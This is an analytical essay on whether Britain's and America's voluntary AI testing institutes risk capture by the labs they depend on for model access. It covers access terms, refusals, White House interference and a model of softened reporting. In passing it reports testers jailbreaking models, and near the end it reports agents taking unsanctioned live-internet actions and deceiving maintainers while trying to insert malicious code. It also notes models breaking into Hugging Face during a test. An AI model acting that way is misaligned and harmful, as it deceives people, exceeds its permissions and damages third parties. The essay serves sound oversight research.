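# Dependence on lab goodwill and the risk of capture in voluntary government AI testing

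## Voluntary government testers and the capture argument

Since late 2023, several governments have set up public institutes that test the most capable AI models, often before release. The companies that build these models are usually called labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No law in Britain or the United States requires labs to submit models for testing, so the institutes there need the labs' consent. Critics argue that this dependence will make the institutes lenient and that their testing will give the labs credibility they have not earned. Defenders answer that a government is better off seeing new models early, and being able to argue with their makers, than waiting for a statute. The main term in this dispute, capture, comes from the study of regulated industries such as railways and banking.

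### The two institutes and their tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the larger of the two main cases. The British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had announced that April, and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which puts it under ministers. By its own account, the institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

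Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It is far smaller, with around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a November 2026 item on the aggregator site Head Topics, also gives $10 million as the yearly allocation and reports that the centre has no permanent head. The extra S in the headline reflects the centre's new name, adopted in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according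 to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Testing begins when a lab gives the institute access to an unreleased model. Testers then set the model tasks and study what it does. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for early work: capabilities that could help someone do harm, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. According to Araujo and colleagues, by May 2024 the British tests had covered whether a model could assist a cyber-attack, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether it could carry out sequences of actions on its own in ways that people might struggle to control, and whether users could talk it out of its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Some tests try to measure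 "uplift", which is how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows.

How much such a test can find depends on the kind of access. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, distinguish black-box access, where testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box access, where they can also examine its internal workings. They also distinguish access before the developer has tuned the model's behaviour from access afterwards. They warn that voluntary access through a developer's ordinary programming interface may be too limited for a thorough evaluation. The lab therefore decides both whether the institute can test a model and how deeply it can examine it.

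The lab decides what to do after a bad result. AISI's founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its tests will not designate any system as safe, and that it takes no responsibility for release decisions. Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel access, block a launch or impose a fine. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, but it is legally guaranteed access and can impose sanctions.

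### Capture and its three routes

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the most influential statement of capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He also proposed detecting capture by looking at who gains from a rule and inferring the rule's purpose from those gains.

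Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think it far too easy to infer capture from who benefits. Almost any rule shifts income from some people to others, so a search for winners will always find some. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Evidence that labs welcome AISI or profit from its tests would fall well short of this standard.

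Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common and that observers are too quick to diagnose strong capture.

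The oldest theories of capture focus on material rewards and threats, such as bribes, the prospect of a well-paid industry job, pressure through friendly legislators, or an agency's need for money from the firms it oversees. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives an example of the last that is close to the situation of a voluntary tester. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator, seemingly courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax supervision. AISI collects no such fees from labs, but a lab can withhold its model from AISI.

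A firm can also influence an agency through information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whom Kwak cites, described how companies swamp regulators with complex submissions. Nicholas Bagley, also a legal scholar, pointed to agencies that rely on a firm's information and lack the means to examine it sceptically. An institute that runs its own tests is partly protected because it doesn't have to take the developer's word for what a model can do. It still depends on the developer for the model, and often for information about how it works.

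Kwak's own contribution is the idea of cultural capture, which can occur without bribes or overwhelming amounts of paperwork. He argues that officials lean towards people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. The supporting experiments come from psychology and economics. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although platoons were assigned at random. In another study, researchers gave some participants "star" status after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and those participants then received better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak infers that such results carry over to officials negotiating with banks, but he says that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) again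 conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than one can disentangle.

In AI testing, guarding against informational capture can make cultural capture more likely. The surest protection against being misled by a lab is to employ people who understand frontier models as well as the lab does, and many of those people have worked at labs.

### Capture of a body that regulates nothing

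All of this literature concerns agencies that make or enforce rules. AISI has no rules to bend in a lab's favour, so the concept of capture needs some adapting before it applies.

Capture may show in an institute's choice of tests. The institute can examine the dangers that a lab already admits and leave out the awkward ones, or it can set tasks too easy to reveal much. Private firms may also help to design the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, which the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. The result was unflattering despite industry involvement, as Scale found that models usually answered even the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use.

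An institute can also favour a lab in how it words a finding, by presenting a failure of safeguards as an area for continued collaboration, or it can say nothing. The founding paper commits AISI to sharing its findings where it can do so "safely, securely and appropriately", which leaves much to its judgement. Capture could also affect the advice that ministers receive in private. In the Hansard exchange *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute's research is advice the government takes "very seriously". If that advice leaned towards the labs, it could shape legislation, even though AISI has no power to legislate.

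Applying the idea of capture to voluntary testers also strains its definition. Carpenter and Moss require intent and action by the industry, but much of the worry about AISI is that it will soften its criticism unprompted because it anticipates a lab's displeasure. Kwak allows that his mechanisms can operate in cases that fall short of strict capture. People debating voluntary testers generally use the term "capture" more loosely, for any persistent bias towards the firms being tested, whoever starts it.

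Even in the looser sense of capture, a change that suits the labs may have another cause. The 2023 paper promised evaluations of bias and systemic discrimination. The institute's current list of example research areas, which ranges from cyber misuse to societal resilience, includes neither. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the accompanying turn towards defence work and pointed to the cyber vulnerabilities of frontier models. But a minister announced the new name and the security focus that went with it. Calling the narrowing capture would require evidence that the labs had sought it.

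### The argument in six premises

No single author sets out the whole case against voluntary testers. Its parts come from different people, some of whom support the institutes.

1. Access rests on consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, observe that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. They wrote shortly after a 17-day interruption that followed a White House request to the labs. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was frank about the position once access had returned. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* he remarks that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is.

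2. The institute's standing rests on access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an operating model that revolves around seeing the most advanced systems before deployment. Ministers defend AISI in the same terms. In June 2026 one told the Lords, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it was among only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. A Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the institute a central part of Britain's attempt to keep a foothold in AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not think it has to stay this way: they want AISI to build up the domestic testing industry and research that depends less on privileged access.

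3. The institute therefore has reason to avoid giving offence. Araujo and colleagues report the concern that closeness between officials and leading companies may create harmful incentives in how governments enforce oversight, and they trace it to an article by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Scientific American* in November 2023. In the American case, Head Topics reports critics' fears that someone could alter or mute findings to favour the industry. Those fears concern political pressure from the White House more than a lab's threat to walk away.

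4. Its staff share the labs' background. Variengien and Martinet note that the British institute had hired top researchers from large AI companies, and they count this as a success in a hard labour market. AISI advertises the same fact about its leadership. The suspicion comes from applying Kwak's work on bank regulators, where movement between agency and industry made the two sides, in his description, the same people at different points in their careers.

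5. Outsiders cannot check the results, because much of what a tester learns is confidential. Variengien and Martinet explain why: information about a model's capabilities is often commercially sensitive and can bear on national security. In the United States even the terms of testing are hidden. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the government had disclosed neither the document nor its metrics nor a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to taking the outputs of AI on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence is needed.

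6. The labs still gain credit for being tested. The idea is much older than AI. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission, he wrote, satisfied the "popular clamor" for government supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal", and it could shield the railroads from hostile legislation. Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, caution that it records one interested observer's prediction and does not prove that the commission behaved as he hoped.

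The argument is weakest in assuming that a tester with a reason to avoid offending labs will actually do so. AISI also has reasons to risk offending them. Ministers pay it to tell them things that the labs would not volunteer, and a tester known for leniency would be worth little to them. Labs are also not entirely free to refuse testing. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses a public body risks stronger enforcement later. The cultural point is uncertain too, because it depends on which group the staff identify with. Kwak contrasts bank regulators, who tended to identify with bankers, with officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom probably joined with strong views about protecting the environment. A researcher who left a lab because its safety work seemed inadequate may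 resemble the second group more than the first.

The last premise, about credit, matters more than its position suggests. Even if dependence, shared background and secrecy all soften what AISI says, the government still learns more about new models than it would without the institute. That would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The public would be better off without the institute only if its existence did some harm of its own, most plausibly by persuading ministers or voters that somebody has the labs under control and that a law can wait.

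### Testing without regulating

Araujo and colleagues took up this possibility in October 2024, in one of the first general studies of the institutes. They compared a "first wave" of British, American and Japanese institutes with similar organisations in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. The first three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues are largely favourable, and argue that being part of government may reduce the risk of capture compared with an industry-led arrangement. But they also report worries that closeness to industry may weaken oversight, especially where it rests on voluntary commitments the companies devised, and that a voluntary relationship may reduce the appetite for effective regulation.

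Araujo and colleagues reply that if other agencies hold the strongest state powers, an institute can work closely with companies, advance the science of testing, and advise those agencies on the risks it finds. Lacking those powers also spares the institute some bureaucracy and political conflict. They recommend that the institutes prioritise transparency and keep to their technical work.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about oversight if the other agencies exist. A chemist who advises a regulator can safely be on good terms with the manufacturer if the regulator is prepared to act on the advice. In Britain it is hard to say which agency has that role for a frontier model before release. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point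 of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That covers a bank or a hospital that adopts a model, but does much less about a lab's decision to launch one, which is why some critics want AISI itself to have statutory powers.

The division of labour does little to ease the worry about appetite, and may add to it. An institute that stays out of regulation to remain welcome at the labs cannot easily tell ministers that voluntary access has failed. Araujo and colleagues describe the opposite design, in which a single agency with both technical expertise and the power to regulate might write sounder rules and draw outside experts into the process. They leave the choice open, as a trade-off the institutes will face as they evolve.

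## Dependence on consent for access

A lab that does not want AISI to examine a model closely can hand the model over late, limit how many questions testers can ask it, or withhold its own test results, all without refusing access. AISI has no legal right to better terms, and the government can still announce after a hurried test that AISI examined the model before release. Although refusals make the news, the terms of access probably influence AISI's findings more.

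### What a lab can hold back

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides the terms of an outside test into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper bases its options for these terms on labs' published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on testing methods. If a lab gives no access before release, evaluators have to wait for the commercial product. The product's safeguards hide the model's full capabilities, and its usage limits may leave evaluators with too few responses for reliable statistics. By then, customers already have access to any dangerous capabilities the evaluators find.

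Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and its value varies a good deal with what the lab agrees to provide. A lab can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It can switch off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and answers. It can also reveal the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These concessions help testers determine whether a model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it.

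Testers who get none of these concessions have to break a model's safeguards before they can measure its capabilities. A New York Times reporter who visited AISI in spring 2026 learned that its team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Breaking safeguards is a useful test in itself, but it takes time away from measuring capabilities. AISI had better terms for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026. It ran Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, this is still black-box access.

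The lab also chooses which version to share. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If a lab shares a model early, it may keep changing it for weeks afterward, and the evaluators will have tested a version that customers never use. If the lab waits for the final version, the evaluators have little time before launch. Sharing both versions would solve the problem but would mean more work for the lab.

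Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, which matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in a thousand attempts. A tester who makes 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need roughly 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. With grey-box access, the tester can estimate such odds more directly from log-probabilities, the scores that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Testers can also train the model further on their own data, which can bring out harmful abilities that prompting misses. White-box access lets them examine and alter the model's internal states, for example to search for signs of dishonesty.

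Information about the model covers its training data, the settings and tools it will run with, the lab's internal test results, and its safeguards. A lab may offer as little as a yes-or-no statement, as when OpenAI assured METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An outsider with the full internal reports could check how the lab had reached those results. Apollo Research, another evaluator, worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues think that full reports and transcripts could help to settle such doubts.

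One paper combines model access and information into three access levels and relates them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | Where it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
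| AL1 | Black-box: testers send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards | Minor updates, or models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers see some internal data and can train the model further | Substantial, such as the lab's test methods and the measured performance of its safeguards | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
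| AL3 | White-box: testers can examine and alter internal states | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | Step-changes in capability, or launches that depend on the test results |

Limited access is weak evidence of bad faith, because a lab may have respectable reasons for staying near the top of this table. Log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. An evaluator's notes on how to bypass safeguards would be valuable to an attacker who stole them, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. However, Charnock and colleagues believe that labs can probably manage these risks with measures already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements. Labs can also provide much of the deeper access through a controlled interface, so that the model never leaves their servers.

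Dependence on a lab's consent for access mainly weakens reassuring results. If AISI finds no dangerous capability in four days of black-box access, the model may be safe, or the testers may have needed another month. A dangerous capability that AISI does find is real, however limited the access was.

### Weeks cut to days

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Although AISI is a government body, it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo, according to Anthropic's own report on the model, cited by Charnock and colleagues. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find the obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

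Access had worsened for at least some testers by July 2026, when several told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testing groups, and quickly used up their allowance. Axios did not identify Britain's AISI as one of the groups affected, so its report is better evidence about outside testing in general than about AISI.

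Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these limits all felt "downstream" of the fact that labs let testers in voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who depend on a lab's goodwill can hardly insist on more time.

Some of the pressure on testers has other causes, however. Labs are racing to release models, and larger tests use more computing power. Testers also need harder tests, because many models now score highly on the routine ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cyber-security test would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A legal right to test models would not cover that cost, though AISI's budget might.

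Some evaluators think testing a model just before launch is out of date. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that a capable, misaligned model could do harm during training or during the lab's own tests. He had a recent example, as OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test that same month. If he is right, outside testers need access to models that a lab has not yet decided to release and may never release. They would depend even more on the lab's consent for this access, because outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists.

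### Refusals from 2024 to late 2026

In spring 2024, when AISI was only a few months old, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited press reports in *Safety first?* that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. The institute took this as a sign that the voluntary agreements were starting to fail.

Access improved over the next two years. By 2025 Anthropic was sharing models during development. In April 2026 it announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August that Britain's access to frontier models before release was "really,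 really unique" and that only the United States had the same access.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on Financial Times reporting, described this as the first time AISI had been excluded from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Comparable American organisations did get access. The exclusion mattered more than it would have for an ordinary product, because AISI could have bought access to an ordinary product and tested it a few weeks late. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners.

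Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham about the matter at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help to keep people safe. The Cabinet Office replied more specifically that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before.

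AISI gave its own account that month in a letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had already complained on 7 September that AISI left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members would be away. His complaint arose from an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and he did not mention Mythos.

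De Zoete acknowledged in his letter that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. He reported that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also pointed to the Astra test and wrote, in a passage quoted by Mint, that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". By that standard, AISI does not need to test every model. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at about the same level, ministers can get a fair idea of what Mythos 5.1 might do from a close look at Astra, but they can learn little about whether Anthropic's safeguards work or whether Mythos 5.1 has odd behaviours of its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest at least grey-box access for models that represent capability jumps.

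On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

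A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had met Donald Trump in New York that week and used the trip to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety. Bloomberg's article in Business Standard called the request a change of US policy, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that nothing was new. AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier seems to support Bloomberg's account, but American agencies may already have reviewed Astra and cleared OpenAI to share it.

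On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had restored access after lobbying by Narayan. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relayed the news the day before he was due to give a speech. In the speech, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

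Narayan's announcement settled less than the headlines suggested. Politico's report had named OpenAI and Anthropic, but Narayan named only one of the models now under test, and it belongs to Google. As The Indian Express noted, ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. When the Mythos story broke, neither Anthropic nor the government would say whether AISI might receive Mythos 5.1 later, and Narayan did not say whether it is among the models now under test.

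The "17 days" often quoted for the interruption is the gap between two news stories, the Politico report on 24 September and the Telegraph report on 11 October. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and nobody has published the date. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, and even that assumes AISI has since received the model. But AISI was never shut out completely during the longer period, because it had Astra at the start of September.

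### Consent from Washington

The labs' reluctance in 2024 and the White House's request in 2026 are different problems for AISI. A lab may refuse because it distrusts the testers, fears a leak or wants to launch on time. AISI can address each of these concerns by being discreet, quick and technically useful, but this helps very little against an instruction from the lab's home government. The official who spoke to Politico cited the companies' nationality and did not complain about AISI's conduct.

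Mythos 5.1 falls between the two. The White House request became public more than three weeks after Anthropic declined to share the model, and Anthropic has never explained its decision. But its launch announcement said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. LBC treats the White House request as the cause of Anthropic's decision, while Stan, following Politico, writes more cautiously that Anthropic appears to have gone along with it. The simplest reading is that the US government's wishes were decisive, but an outsider cannot rule out that Anthropic had its own reasons and found the request convenient.

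In June the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. Hansard records a peer complaining in the House of Lords that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. In September the administration only made a request, and Anthropic still seems to have complied.

If the White House made the decision about access, AISI would have gained nothing by flattering Anthropic over the summer in the hope of seeing its next model. De Zoete's trusted relationships with the labs did not prevent AISI from losing access to Mythos 5.1, and access returned only after a British minister had lobbied the White House. A tester that understood this would have less reason to soften its criticism of the labs.

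AISI would have more reason to be careful about the US administration. It might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed the White House over its AI policy, and British ministers who had just negotiated the return of access might prefer that it did. There is no evidence that either has happened. Such hesitation would not be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the pressure would come from a foreign government rather than the industry, but the public would lose in much the same way.

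A lasting rule that American agencies test first would leave AISI less time to test, even if it never lost access to another model. If a lab finishes a model four weeks before launch and the US review takes three weeks, AISI has one week left, roughly what it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The American centre is poorly equipped to review models quickly. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and its last director resigned after a few months.

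That centre has the opposite problem from AISI's. It is in the same country as the labs and works for the government they have most reason to please, but the serious threats to its work in 2026 came from the White House. In April, days after its director, a former Anthropic researcher, was appointed, the administration asked him to resign. It later told the centre to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June. Meanwhile, OpenAI was talking to officials about preserving the centre's power. So a lab defended the voluntary tester against the tester's own government. One would not expect this from the capture argument, although a sceptic could reply that labs naturally defend a tester they find comfortable.

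A British law could give AISI a legal right to demand access from labs that do business in Britain, but it could not force the US government to let a model leave the United States. The Ada Lovelace Institute called in July 2026 for a regulator able to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August, Narayan said he would consider regulation if it became the right tool. The government had not taken that step by December, when Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

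### Refusal as punishment

The capture argument would be much stronger with evidence that a lab had shut AISI out for criticising it. Nobody quoted by ITPro, Stan, Bloomberg or eWeek on the 2026 refusals alleges this. The Financial Times reported that British officials were worried about a protectionist shift among American companies. This does not prove that no lab has retaliated, because a lab would not publicise such a decision and a tester hoping to regain access would have reason to keep quiet.

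The timing of the Mythos 5.1 case is suspicious. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions but published the incidents, some of which involved agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Within weeks, Anthropic withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1.

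The comparison with OpenAI makes retaliation unlikely. AISI had reported the same kind of misconduct by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI later gave AISI access to Astra. Anthropic left out every organisation outside the United States, most of which had presumably published no criticism of it. AISI had not lost access over earlier bad results either. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude, and Anthropic had still chosen it as the only foreign government body to have access to Mythos.

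Chan's remark about staying on a lab's good side probably refers to penalties milder than losing access altogether. An annoyed lab could allow five days of testing instead of ten, lower the cap on queries, or withhold an internal report as too sensitive to share. These changes would not make the news, and the testers themselves might be unable to distinguish them from the effects of a rushed launch or an overloaded server. The fact that no punitive refusals are known is therefore only weak evidence that labs don't impose these smaller penalties.

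AISI could make reductions in access easier to spot by publishing the terms of every test, including the model version it received, how many days it had, what query limits and safeguards applied, and which documents it was given. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access so that labs, evaluators and policymakers could describe access in the same words. If AISI reported its level each time, outsiders could check whether a lab gave it less access after a critical report.

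## Softened criticism of the labs

A tester that fears losing some or all of its access to a model can protect itself by writing a milder report. Softened criticism means delaying, rewording, narrowing or withholding findings to protect the tester's relationship with a lab. The definition includes the motive because testers also do these things for good reasons. AISI would be right to leave out the steps by which a model could help someone culture a pathogen. If a lab points out that the testers misread a transcript, they should correct the finding, even though the correction makes the lab look better. Waiting a few weeks to publish while a lab repairs a flaw protects the lab's customers.

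One can tell softening from restraint by asking what the tester would have published if the lab had no say over its access. The tester would have left out the pathogen instructions anyway, so omitting them is restraint. But suppose a draft calls a safeguard "weak", the lab complains without disputing the evidence, and the final version calls it "an area for further work". A tester with guaranteed access would probably have kept "weak". Outsiders can seldom apply this test because they see only the final version.

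Limited evidence also produces cautious reports. A tester with four days of black-box access should hedge its findings, and this benefits the lab that restricted the access, even though nobody has softened the criticism.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave the most direct testimony about the pressure on testers when he told Axios in July 2026 that they have to stay on the labs' "good side". He was speaking about outside evaluators generally and did not mention AISI or claim that he or anyone else had toned down a finding. His remark is good evidence that testers feel they must keep labs happy, but it doesn't show what they would give up to do so.

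### An illustrative model of the incentive

Imagine a tester deciding whether to publish an unflattering finding. Let b be the value it places on publishing, V the value of its future access to the lab's models, and p the chance, by the tester's own estimate, that publishing will cost it that access. The tester publishes if

b > p × V

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AISI. If b is 10 and V is 100, the threshold is p = 0.1. A tester that puts the risk at 5% expects to lose 5 and publishes, while one that puts it at 20% expects to lose 20 and holds back.

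A tester may soften its criticism without any threat from the lab, because p is only the tester's estimate. A tester that wrongly puts the risk at 20% will do so even if the lab has no intention of retaliating. Gossip about another evaluator who fell out of favour could be enough to make a tester hold back. A 50% chance of losing a fifth of the value of access is also an expected loss of 10, so the fear of fewer testing days or a tighter query limit can have the same effect as a small risk of exclusion.

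A tester can criticise a lab more freely when several labs cooperate. If V is spread evenly over four labs and only the criticised lab would retaliate, the tester risks losing 25 instead of 100, and the threshold rises to p = 0.4. This protection disappears if the labs act together, or if one instruction from Washington can end several labs' cooperation at once. It is also weaker when one lab is well ahead of the rest, because access to that lab is then worth much more than a quarter of the total.

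Shutting out a critic may also hurt the lab. If newspapers and members of Parliament would treat a refusal as an admission of guilt, the tester may lower its estimate of p from 0.2 to 0.05, which reduces the expected loss from 20 to 5 and makes publishing worthwhile again. But this deterrent works only when outsiders can see the refusal and connect it to the report, which would be hard if the lab cut a ten-day test to seven days.

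The choice is rarely between full publication and silence. A tester can keep most of a finding's value and avoid most of the risk by changing the wording, as in this invented case with V at 100:

| Choice | Value of publishing | Estimated chance of losing access | Expected loss | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish in full | 10 | 0.20 | 20 | −10 |
| Publish in softer words | 7 | 0.05 | 5 | +2 |
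| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tester softens its criticism, and its staff can do so with a fairly clear conscience because the public learns more than if the tester said nothing.

In the model, with p at 0.05 and V at 100, a tester publishes every finding worth more than 5 and drops the rest. It publishes alarming results but drops smaller ones, such as a finding that a safeguard works less well than the lab claimed or that the lab ran an internal test carelessly. So even if AISI publishes several startling reports a year, it could still be softening its criticism.

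For a government body, b may be smaller than it looks, because AISI can warn ministers and the lab privately, and b measures only what informing the public adds. AISI published findings on OpenAI's models on 1 December 2026, and the prime minister received them before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. An official who has already briefed the prime minister may feel that the most important reader has the facts.

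The model leaves out the risks of withholding findings. Staff can resign and talk, and a leaked finding that AISI had suppressed would do more damage than a published one. Ministers would also start to doubt AISI's reassuring results. These risks give AISI a reason to publish, especially when many people know about a finding.

### AISI's critical findings of 2026

Within eight weeks, AISI published two reports that each named a lab's current model and described it behaving badly. One would expect few such reports if fear of losing access determined what AISI published.

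The first was its account of the unsanctioned actions during July's cyber-security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, directed at real people or organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. It attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two, both from a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived its maintainers, one of whom refused the code.

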